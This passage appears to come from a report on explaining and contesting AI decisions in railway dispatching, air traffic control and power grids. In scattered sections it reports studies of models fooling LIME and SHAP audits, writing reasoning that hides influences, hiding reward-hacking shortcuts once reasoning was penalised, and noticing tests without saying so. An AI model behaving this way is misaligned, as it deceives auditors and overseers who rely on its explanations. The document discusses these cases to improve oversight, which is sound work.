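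An auditor can find a counterfactual without access to the model's internals. They can rerun the model with E's time at 8.5 minutes, halfway between 6 and 11, and keep halving the range in which the answer changes. Five runs locate the turning point to within 10 seconds. The explanation is faithful at each point tested because the answers come from the model.

It is less reliable between those points. A learned model might send F first at 9 minutes and E first again at 10, so a single threshold would be misleading. A model trained only on fast expresses might send E first at every running time. The search would then find no turning point, which would mean that the model ignores E's running time.

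With an optimiser such as ADA-PMB, five full solver runs at 60 seconds each would take five minutes, longer than the four available at the junction, unless the railway ran them in parallel. A second run might also put F first only because the solver stopped at a different plan within its 10 percent limit. An explanation that attributed the result to the change in running time would then be wrong.

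Reinforcement learning makes it harder to explain why a model sent E first rather than F. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, define the aim of a reinforcement learning program as the largest expected sum of rewards over the whole period ahead. Such a program may send E first to prevent a jam half an hour later, and a list of present inputs would not mention that jam. Simulating both orders would show the jam. DB's KI Dispo already simulates the effect of an action up to an hour ahead, so a dispatcher could compare two such forecasts. The comparison would still be evidence about the simulated railway, and it could justify sending E first even if the model did so for a different reason.

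### Simple models that imitate complex ones

A surrogate is a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one. When a surrogate is used as an explanation, the complex model still makes the decisions, so an auditor has to know how often the two agree and in which situations. The decision tree that imitated a power grid controller differed in that it was meant to replace the controller.

Suppose a short decision tree agrees with a dispatching model in 950 of 1,000 recorded decisions. If 60 of the 1,000 decisions came from disruptions, and 40 of the 50 disagreements were among them, the tree matched the model in only a third of the disrupted cases, which are the ones investigators mostly care about. A supplier should therefore report agreement separately for disrupted traffic, as with failure rates.

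Other surrogates cover only a single decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to the inputs, runs the complex model on each version, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. At the junction, the simple model would lower *D* by 1 for each extra minute of E's running time, which correctly implies a reversal at 8 minutes.

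Now suppose F misses its slot on the next line if it waits more than 11 minutes, which adds 5 to the cost. F waits 10 minutes in the recommended plan, so small changes don't trigger the penalty and LIME's answer stays the same. But the decision now reverses just above 7 minutes. Wider changes would trigger the penalty, but a straight line fitted across the resulting jump in cost would be wrong on both sides. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting that the dispatcher never sees.

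*Explainable AI for delivery route optimization using Reinforcement Learning* compared readable rules, Shapley values and LIME on the same problem. If such methods disagree, at least one is probably misleading, or they explain different things. Agreement is weaker evidence, for the reason the NASA study illustrates.

### Reasons from an optimiser

An optimiser has written constraints, so it can explain a plan by listing the constraints that are binding, which a neural network can't do. A constraint is binding if the plan meets it with nothing to spare. When E goes first, the rule that F must enter at least 6 minutes after E is binding, because E enters at 10:04 and F at 10:10. The rule that F can't enter before it arrives at 10:00 has 10 minutes to spare. The list would therefore show that F waits until 10:10 because E occupies the section from 10:04.

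Solvers can also calculate how much a binding constraint adds to the total. If E needed only 5 minutes, F could enter at 10:09 and the total would fall from 10 to 9, so each minute of E's running time adds 1. In a busy area, following the binding constraints backwards can show that F waits for E, which waits for a third train several stations away.

But this explains the times and assumes the order. If the optimiser had sent F first, the explanation would be that E waits because F occupies the section until 10:12, and it would be equally true. The order is a yes-or-no choice, and solvers calculate these costs only after fixing such choices. Anyone who wants to know why E goes first has to add the rule "F before E", solve again, and compare the two plans.

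In a larger area, this can show why F waits, which an optimality gap does not. Suppose the original plan has an objective value of 100, where lower is better, and the best plan found with F first has a value of 108. If 7 of the extra 8 come from G, a third train that loses its platform, then F is waiting mainly to keep that platform free. The solver must also prove that no plan with F first has a value below 100. If its lower bound for such plans is only 97, one of them may be better than the original, and the explanation about G may only reflect where the search stopped.

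Machine learning can also make a prediction look like a rule. *A Data-Driven Problem Reduction Framework for Local Train Rescheduling in Station Areas* speeds up an exact solver by using learned models to fix some trains' usual routes before the search begins. If a report then listed "E must use track 2" as a binding constraint, readers might mistake a prediction that the solver could not change for a fact about the station. ADA-PMB avoids this because its solver can depart from the learned hints. Where a system fixes choices in advance, its report should mark them as predictions.

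### Experiments that exposed false explanations

Convincing explanations can be false. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a neural network. When they replaced the trained network's internal numbers with random ones, some methods highlighted almost the same parts as before, so those highlights could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

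Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a supplier could deceive an auditor. They built a program that predicted reoffending from race alone, and added a detector for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. When the detector recognised one, the program based its prediction on a harmless feature instead. LIME stopped listing race as the main reason, although race still decided every real case. The trick also worked on SHAP, though less reliably.

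A dispatching system could hide a preference for one operator in the same way, because a test train that is 600 metres of freight with the acceleration of an express is easy to recognise as artificial. An auditor can make this much harder by testing with recorded traffic, changed only in realistic ways, such as a slightly later arrival. Adding up the actual delays by operator is safer still, because a supplier can't disguise actual delays by detecting the test.

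These weaknesses remain a concern in 2026. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe post hoc explanations as a representation of the model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that such explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and call for measures of faithfulness and stability to check that an explanation corresponds to a real causal influence.

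Counterfactuals are the easiest to check in this way because they make a definite prediction. For the junction, an auditor would rerun the model with E at 7 minutes 50 seconds and at 8 minutes 10 seconds, and see whether the order changes. If the auditor did this for 299 independently chosen decisions and every explanation passed, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all such explanations are false. An attribution of +5 is harder to test because it is an average over artificial situations. The auditor can still set the supposedly important feature to its baseline value and see whether the output changes. They can also repeat the calculation with another seed to see whether the ranking stays the same.

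### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out factors that affected the answer, even though it looks like the kind of explanation a dispatcher would want and, unlike an explanation written afterwards, may help to produce the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers, almost never mentioning the pattern. Newer models trained extensively on reasoning mention such influences more often, but still not reliably. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet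 mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

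Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty led the model to leave them out. The experiment was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

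The optimisers and learned models described earlier write no reasoning, so Google's result does not show whether ADA-PMB or the Magdeburg model is faithful. It would matter if a railway used a language model to choose the order of trains. If the railway penalised the model for writing reasoning such as "this freight train belongs to a competitor, so it can wait", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and hold the train anyway. The railway should penalise the unfair decision, not the reasoning, because it may need the reasoning to discover later problems.

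A railway is perhaps more likely to use a language model to put an optimiser's result into words. The text is then a post hoc explanation, whatever the language model's own reasoning looks like. The dispatcher might read that F is waiting because E carries passengers with connections, when the optimiser received only a weight of 1.5. A fixed template, such as "F would go first if E needed more than [number] minutes", prevents invented reasons, though it is less fluent. The number comes from rerunning the optimiser.

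### Reading a model's internals

If written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can look at the numbers inside the model while it works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and a finding by OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors, described a similar move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

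Partial readings of a model's internal activity are already useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting a language model's internal activity into words. One model is trained to describe the activity, and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, however, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

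The tools also change quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy data had corrupted some readings from a tool that shows which concepts a model is using, and improved the tool. An investigator who relies on such a reading should keep the versions of both the tool and the model. Lindsey's team already uses descriptions of internal activity to monitor models in service, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

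Little of this transfers directly to today's dispatching systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' two describing models both start as copies of the language model under study, but a copy of a network that has only processed train positions couldn't write sentences. Researchers can instead train a small program to detect whether the network's internal numbers contain, for example, E's running time. Finding it would not prove that the network used it, so they would also have to alter those numbers and see whether the recommendation changed.

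At the junction, altering the running time itself is much simpler, because a dispatching system's inputs have names and units. There is no such list of a language model's possible reasons, which is partly why its developers have to examine its internals. Reading the internals of a dispatching network would be most useful when the network responds to something that no single input describes, such as a jam likely to form twenty minutes later from the positions of thirty trains.

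## What a dispatcher can judge in the time available

An auditor can test an explanation by rerunning the model, but the dispatcher at the junction has four minutes to respond to the recommendation "E first". To stop a bad decision in that time, a dispatcher has to see the recommendation, understand it, notice that it is wrong and still be able to change it. Completing one of these steps doesn't guarantee completing the next. A dispatcher who knows that express minutes count 1.5 times as much understands why the system prefers E, and may accept the recommendation more readily for that reason. A colleague who has never heard of the weights, but who took the engineers' call about the speed restriction that morning, can tell that something is wrong. If the signaller's line is busy, neither dispatcher can do much to change the decision.

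### The last time to decide

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a useful idea from power grids called the last time to decide, which is the deadline for an action's effect minus the time the action takes. If telephoning the signaller and setting a route at the junction take 90 seconds in total, the dispatcher must decide by 09:58:30 for F to have its route by 10:00. That leaves two and a half of the four minutes for making the decision.

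A late correction can be worse than none. If F starts *x* minutes late, it clears the section at 10:12 plus *x*, and the weighted delay is

*x* + 1.5 × (8 + *x*) = 12 + 2.5*x*

With the speed restriction, sending E first gives a total of 15, so switching to F is better only if *x* is below 1.2, meaning that F starts before 10:01:12. A dispatcher who remembers the restriction at 10:00 and telephones at once would get F moving at 10:01:30, for a total of 15.75, so it is better to keep the plan even though the dispatcher has correctly found an error in it. In practice the deadline is even earlier, because F's driver will have started braking for the red signal.

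Other decisions allow more time. According to Mussi and colleagues, a dispatcher has minutes to respond to a railway emergency, and from minutes to a few hours to reroute trains around an obstruction.

### One minute and five conflicts

After reading a recommendation from ADA-PMB, a dispatcher must also search for the train numbers in the main control system, as Zieger and Richta point out. The dispatcher must then judge the recommendation and telephone the signaller. If reading takes 5 seconds, searching 15 and the call 40, these three steps fill a minute and leave no time in it to judge the recommendation.

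DB's planned design would remove the search and most of the calls. With five conflicts open, the dispatcher would then have 12 seconds for each, with 7 left after reading it. These timings are illustrative, but they give an idea of which checks could fit.

| Check | What the dispatcher needs | Possible with five conflicts open? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the trains where the recommendation assumes? | The recommendation beside the live traffic | Yes |
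| Is a running time or track closure out of date? | The assumed value on the screen, and knowledge of the track | Yes, if the screen shows the value |
| Is the other order better at this junction? | The weighted delay for both orders | Only if the system has already calculated both |
| What would the other order do to trains elsewhere? | A simulation or another solver run | No |
| Do the recommendations favour one operator? | Months of decisions | No |

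Dividing the minute equally among the recommendations is probably a mistake. If it takes 30 seconds to find an error, a dispatcher who spends 7 on each recommendation finds none, while one who checks two and accepts the other three might find one. The display can help the dispatcher choose which to check. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests an alert when a tool recommends an action for the first time. This wouldn't help at the junction, because sending an express first is ordinary. An alert for narrow margins would work better there, since the recommendation fails if E needs 8 minutes instead of 6.

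### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Airline dispatchers who plan a route before departure have more time than this. In 2021, Alaska Airlines became the first airline to use Flyways, a planning platform made by the company that later won the SMART contract. The airline operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, and a team near Seattle guides most of them. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes dispatchers with up to five screens of traffic, weather and wind data. Flyways combines these data, forecasts conditions along the way and suggests routes that might be more efficient. The dispatcher can compare the options, try others and then choose the route.

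The dispatchers were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's control centre, told Rose that it took a while to convince them that Flyways was an aid and wouldn't "run rogue and make weird decisions". They came round fairly quickly once they saw results. The airline credits Flyways with saving tens of thousands of hours in the air and about a million gallons of fuel a year. (The hours are probably a total for several years. At the rate of saving that the FAA reports for SMART, 20,000 hours would come to more than 9 million gallons.)

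These results are decent evidence that the suggestions are usually good, but weak evidence that a dispatcher would catch a bad one. Suppose one suggestion in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that isn't obvious on the screen. The chance that a dispatcher's first 100 suggestions are all free of such mistakes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Most dispatchers would therefore learn to trust the software before they saw it fail badly. If they then missed a mistake, it might only waste some fuel, and nobody would trace it back to the suggestion.

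Peyton's dispatchers also worried about weird decisions, which are the easiest kind to catch. A plausible route based on an outdated weather forecast is much harder to catch. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) warned in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that planning tools often have an incomplete model of the world, which makes them "brittle" in situations their designers didn't anticipate. Dispatchers are also likely to have little practice in those situations.

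High trust may make the rare error harder to catch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people's trust in an AI assistant with how they treated its next piece of advice. Over-reliance, or following wrong advice, rose with trust (the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.78) and was highest among people who rated their trust at 9 or 10. Under-reliance, or rejecting good advice, was highest where trust was below 5. The participants weren't dispatchers, and the researchers pooled everyone at the same level of trust, which tends to make correlations look stronger than they would be for single decisions. Still, over-reliance could plausibly rise with trust among dispatchers using Flyways too, which suggests that an airline shouldn't treat growing trust as purely good.

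### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

Suppose a dispatcher sees 100 recommendations, 10 of them bad. With one display, the dispatcher accepts 85 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. With another, the dispatcher accepts 80 good ones and all 10 bad ones. Acceptance is 90 percent in both cases, but the dispatcher caught half the errors with the first display and none with the second. An experiment can detect this difference only if it includes bad recommendations and records how often people accept them. Most experiments on AI advice in control rooms have not measured this.

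One of the most careful studies comes from MAHALO, a European research project. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues worked with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and could use the data from 32. Controllers do a different task from dispatchers, but they too must judge advice quickly. They first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that advised them to turn one of two converging aircraft.

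The researchers varied the source of the advice and the information on the display. The advice imitated the controller's own habits, imitated those of the whole group, or came from a program that optimised the solution and ignored habits. The display showed only the advised heading, added a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, or added both the diagram and a text explanation that included the distance the advice aimed to keep between the aircraft. Each controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. The researchers measured acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time, and how far the controller changed the separation distance.

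The source of the advice mattered, though not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, but in one of the Swedish scenarios, they preferred advice based on their own or the group's habits. Workload differed in only one of the four scenarios, where it rose as the advice became less like the controller's habits.

More explanation had no significant overall effect, and the trend was slightly negative. This is probably because controllers compared the stated distance with the one they would have chosen. Those who usually kept about the same distance as the optimised advice responded as well or better with more information. The others generally agreed with the advice less and changed the distance more. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median change was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second.

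Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding need not raise agreement. This sensibly corrects the idea that a good explanation is one people accept. But the controllers who changed the advice hadn't necessarily found anything wrong with it. The optimised advice aimed for separations of 6.6 to 10.7 nautical miles, all above the usual minimum of 5, so they were mostly choosing between safe solutions by personal preference. None of the study's seven measures recorded whether a controller caught an error.

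*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* has a grid that labels advice "Perfect AI" if it matches the controller's approach and comes with an explanation, because the AI is "doing the right thing, and I understand why". At the junction, a model that imitated a dispatcher who always favours expresses would wrongly recommend E first and could explain its recommendation. The grid would still label this advice "Perfect AI", which makes the error easy to miss.

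People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In an earlier project, researchers secretly replayed controllers' own past solutions to them as automated advice. The controllers accepted these more often than other advice, but sometimes rejected them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran simulations with 14 controllers to find out why, and tested bias against the source as one possible cause (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Neither accepting nor rejecting advice therefore proves how carefully a controller checked it.

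### When an explanation takes too long to read

A second European project, ARTIMATION, gave its participants a time limit. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who had almost finished training. Each participant watched 45 seconds of traffic that contained a conflict, saw a program's proposed solution for up to 60 seconds, and then drew their own.

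The plain display showed only the solution and the instructions to give each aircraft. The heat map added areas where aircraft could safely turn and areas where they would conflict. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment when a solution would still work. Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

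| Statement | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the program proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the program proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
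| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The extra material made the solution harder to take in, and participants felt they understood the reasons no better than with the plain display. Trust didn't differ significantly between displays. All 11 experts preferred the plain solution, mainly because they could decide faster. Among the students, 6 would choose the plain solution for future use, 3 the heat map and 1 the storyboard. Familiarity may explain some of this, because the plain display resembled tools the experts already knew, and they had little training with the others.

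Participants had up to a minute for one conflict and no other tasks, which is generous compared with real work. Several said such explanations would suit planning or training better than live control. Students liked the heat map partly because it let them work out their own route, and participants noted that it let them allow for factors the program might not have data on, such as turbulence. This is similar to the missing speed restriction, but the study didn't test such a case. Like MAHALO, it measured how people felt about the advice, not whether they caught mistakes in it.

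Experience made a large difference. Students trusted the advice more than experts did and were more likely to doubt their own solution when the program's differed. Experts tended to start from their own solution and ask whether the program's was better. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* likewise found that less experienced controllers perceived a greater effect of AI on their work than experts did. An operator that tests a display only on senior staff may therefore underestimate the risk that new recruits will rely on it too much.

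Faster responses can also be misleading. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* compared two ways of displaying the same air traffic conflict. One display led to quicker responses and fewer commands but smaller safety margins, especially in light traffic. Those margins may still have been sufficient, but someone who measured only speed would have missed the difference.

### The missing evidence from railways

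Much less is known about train dispatchers. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reviews 25 recent studies on explainability, trust or situational awareness. Only 2 concerned railways, 7 covered explainability and 11 involved users in assessing the system. The review found that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously.

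The European project AI4REALNET may fill some of this gap. By September 2025 it had protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience, but CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* gives no results from human participants. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related program that lets dispatchers inspect the reasons for each local decision and adjust the program within fixed limits. The paper reports that the program resolved all five simulated disruptions, while a deliberately simple baseline became deadlocked in every one, and states that no user studies have been done. A doctoral project at Utrecht University, with the Dutch companies NS and ProRail, is studying how AI changes railway planners' decisions.

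A railway could run the missing experiment itself. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 40 flawed recommendations per display to distinguish a display with which dispatchers catch 50 percent of flaws from one with which they catch 80 percent. If 1 recommendation in 20 is flawed, so that dispatchers don't come to expect errors, each display requires 800 recommendations. Split among 20 dispatchers, that is 40 each, or two hours in a simulator at three minutes per recommendation. A good system would produce far fewer flaws than 1 in 20, so the dispatchers would probably be more alert than in real service, and the experiment would overestimate the share of flaws they catch.

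### Whether explanations help oversight

People who favour explanations point out that dispatchers may ignore good advice if they can't see the reasons for it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some support for this. It cites a study in which judges ignored helpful AI recommendations on bail, and a review which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it. In its own experiment on answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7 percent of the cases where they could have been. An explanation can also reveal that the advice rests on something the dispatcher knows to be wrong, such as the 6-minute running time.

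The argument against explanations is that they can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites research in which teams shown explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of examining its suggestions, and another study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match the AI's.

Dispatchers sometimes reject good advice and sometimes accept bad advice. Which error matters more in transport depends on their consequences as well as how often they occur. Rejecting good advice normally causes some delay. Accepting bad advice may also cause only delay, but it could send a train into a tunnel it can't leave or overload an air traffic controller's sector.

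The content of the explanation probably determines which effect is stronger. "E first, because it has priority and will clear quickly" gives the dispatcher two reasons to agree but nothing to check. The 8-minute turning point is a number they can check. An explanation that includes such a number should help when the dispatcher has a source of information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. If the dispatcher has only a screen fed by the same data, even an excellent explanation can't expose the missing speed restriction, and it may well do harm by making the dispatcher feel that they have checked.

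Time matters in a similar way, because someone with 7 seconds can read one number but will probably take three paragraphs as a sign of careful analysis. The experiments above are consistent with this, but none tested it directly.

### Evidence for several options

A tool can also present several options instead of recommending one. GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses in its control room, finds ways to relieve overloaded power lines by switching connections at substations. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for plans that perform well but differ from one another, and scores them on how well they protect the grid and how complicated they are to carry out. According to *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), it gives operators evidence for and against a range of options rather than a recommendation they can only accept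 or reject. The operators make every decision and carry it out themselves.

The order in which operators work matters as much as the number of options. An operator first looks at what will happen under the default plan, finds the hours with overloads and examines the affected lines. The operator then opens the alternatives, compares them and looks at the switching steps for the best one. By then the operator has formed a view of the problem to judge the proposals against.

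At the junction, a display of this kind might look as follows.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| E first | Lowest weighted delay, 10 against 12 | F waits 10 minutes; no longer the best if E needs more than 8 minutes in the section |
| F first | Weighted delay stays at 12 however slowly E runs | E waits 8 minutes |

A dispatcher who knows about the speed restriction can see immediately that F should go first. One who doesn't know can at least see that only the first option depends on E's speed. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) applies similar reasoning to power grids, where planning tools have to simplify the physics. If the model is slightly wrong, an operator or a more detailed simulation can still choose between the alternatives. This works only if the options depend on different assumptions. Five plans that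 all send E first, each on a different track, would appear to offer a wide choice but would all make the same mistake about E's speed.

TenneT's experience with the tool is encouraging, but the evaluation was small. All 8 of its users, all senior operators, took part and worked through the same 11 tasks. Four needed no help, nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69. Only three operators rated workload and usability, and the researchers had picked two of them because they did so well on the tasks. Those three rated usability at 92 and workload at 0, though the workload rating more likely reflects an easy test than a tool that takes no effort to use.

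Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they included no situation in which the AI gave poorer advice, and that stress might change the results. They argue that showing several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, which seems likely but remains untested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* adds that GridOptions still lacks a measure of uncertainty, and that operators can't enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. Being able to make that comparison would be particularly valuable, since it would let an operator test a suspicion.

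The approach also takes time, so it suits SMART and Flyways, whose users can often plan well before a flight leaves, better than it suits a dispatcher with one minute to resolve five conflicts. The dispatcher at the junction could use about two short rows at most.

### What happens when overrides become rare

Dispatchers can reject a bad recommendation only if they can still work out a better one. Around Frankfurt, staff left about 30 percent of ADA-PMB's merging recommendations unused. At that rate, a dispatcher who receives 40 recommendations a shift may have to find a different solution up to 12 times. At 1 percent, this would happen about twice in a five-day week, and hardly ever during a major disruption. A fall in the override rate could mean that the recommendations have improved or that dispatchers have stopped checking them, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

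Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, compare expertise to a muscle that weakens without exercise, and note that people learn from AI output only if they engage with it mentally. Automation can also reduce workload while leaving operators less prepared for its failures, a point Mancuso and colleagues make that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's work in 1983. Some of ARTIMATION's participants feared that controllers like themselves who trusted the tool would implement its suggestions without checking and gradually lose vigilance and skill. Two warned that trainees who used it too early might copy its strategy before developing their own.

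These fears are reasonable, but the experiments can't confirm them, because an ARTIMATION session lasted no more than two hours and skill loss would take months or years. To detect skill loss, a railway would have to test the same dispatchers repeatedly, with and without recommendations.

Some precautions take little enough effort to adopt before that evidence exists. In quiet periods, the system could hold back a few recommendations each shift until the dispatcher has chosen an order for the trains, and then show both solutions side by side. This would take seconds and keep the dispatcher in practice. It wouldn't prepare anyone for a closed main line with thirty trains approaching, so the railway would also need simulator sessions in which the software is switched off or gives wrong recommendations. If dispatchers caught fewer of these planted errors each year, that would warn the railway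 that they were getting worse at spotting the software's mistakes, which the override rate could not show.

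## Contesting a decision: override, complaint and appeal

A dispatcher who catches a mistake can reject the recommendation before it takes effect, but the company that runs freight train F can't. It may not know that software was involved, because all its driver saw was a red signal.

Contesting a decision means trying to get it changed or put right. The challenger has to know about the decision and have grounds for calling it wrong. Somebody must also have the authority to change it, and the change or compensation must come early enough to be useful. An explanation mainly helps with the grounds. If the freight company receives a perfect account of why E went first but nobody will reconsider the weights, the company still can't contest the decision.

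### Who holds the evidence

| Challenge | What the challenger has to show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher overrides "E first" | A fact that the software lacks, such as the speed restriction | The dispatcher, or a colleague at the end of a telephone |
| A freight company complains about priority | That the weights are unjustified, or that the railway applies them unevenly | The infrastructure manager |
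| A dispatcher disputes a disciplinary penalty | What the screen showed, how much time there was, and the true state of the track | The employer |
| An injured passenger claims damages | That the decision or a software defect caused the injury | The railway and its supplier |

Of the three routes, only the override can save F its ten minutes, and it is the only one where the challenger is likely to have the decisive evidence already. According to Zieger and Richta, ADA-PMB also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for anonymous feedback. Anonymity protects staff who criticise the software, but it also prevents the developers from asking them what was wrong.

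A dispatcher may later have to defend a correct override. Suppose the dispatcher remembers the speed restriction and sends F first, and a manager questions this a week later. According to the system's data, the override raised the weighted delay from 10 to 12, when it actually cut the delay from 15 to 12. To prove this, the dispatcher needs the decision record and the engineers' notice of the restriction, and the employer holds both.

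An injured passenger starts with even less evidence. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software that goes on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case. That helps if the software was defective, but if somebody at the railway forgot to enter a speed restriction, the passenger has to bring a claim against the railway instead.

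An airline that thinks SMART delays its flights unfairly has a different problem, because the FAA, its own regulator, holds the data.

### Appeals under European rail law

European train operators can take complaints about traffic management to an independent regulator. Article 55 of Directive 2012/34/EU, the EU's main law on railway access, requires every member state to have a rail regulator that is independent of the infrastructure manager and the operators. Article 56 lets any company that applies for track capacity appeal to this regulator if it believes the infrastructure manager has treated it unfairly. The EU added traffic management to the list of subjects for appeal in 2016 because biased traffic management could distort competition, according to a recital to the amending law reproduced by EU Monitor.

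For an appeal, the regulator can demand any data it needs from the infrastructure manager or any third party involved in the country. That should include a software supplier based there, though one abroad may be harder to reach. They must supply the data within a month, or six weeks in exceptional cases, and the regulator can fine anyone who refuses. It then has six weeks to decide. Its decision is binding and public, and a court can review it.

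The regulator also has up to a month to begin its enquiries, so an appeal can easily take more than three months. That is far too late for F, so the company should complain about the rule that will apply to its later trains. Article 56 allows this because it also covers the criteria in the network statement and the statement itself, in which the infrastructure manager publishes its conditions of access. If the weight of 1.5 appears there, the company can challenge every decision that depends on it in a single appeal.

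As the rules stand, the weights used to rank trains' delays might not be published. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026) will require infrastructure managers to publish their rules for handling deviations from the timetable, starting with the timetable that takes effect on December 14, 2030. It allows them to use optimisation instead of fixed priority rules, and the published rules may then consist of procedures, criteria and targets such as minimising delay minutes. A railway could argue that publishing "we minimise weighted delay" is enough. Regulators should reject that argument, because nobody can work out which train goes first without knowing the weights.

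From the end of 2027, the regulation will also entitle operators to data about their own services, including running times, forecasts and disruptions. The list doesn't include the options the software rejected or their scores. The freight company will therefore know how long F waited, but will still need the regulator to find out whether the wait was justified.

These powers may be weaker in practice than on paper. A 2025 report published by the Council of the European Union lists the role of the regulator among the areas where faults are most common in the national laws that implement the directive.

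### Showing bias in thousands of small decisions

F's ten-minute wait is easy to defend, since 10 is less than 12, and a thousand other waits may be just as easy to defend. To show bias, the freight company has to decide whether to accuse the railway of applying the weights unevenly or of choosing unfair weights, because evidence for one accusation is of little use in judging the other.

For uneven application, the best evidence comes from near-ties, in which both orders cost almost the same. A neutral system should favour each side about equally often. Suppose the regulator finds 2,000 near-ties between the freight company's trains and those of the infrastructure manager's sister company, and the freight company lost 1,080 of them. With even odds it would lose about 1,000, and the standard deviation would be

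√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22

The excess of 80 is about 3.6 standard deviations. Chance would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, in fewer than one in 2,000 such samples. At ten minutes each, the 80 extra losses add up to 800 minutes of waiting, although no single decision looks wrong.

The same 54 percent would show little in a sample of 100 near-ties, because chance produces an imbalance at least that large about half the time. Linked decisions also weaken the evidence. If the 2,000 decisions carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

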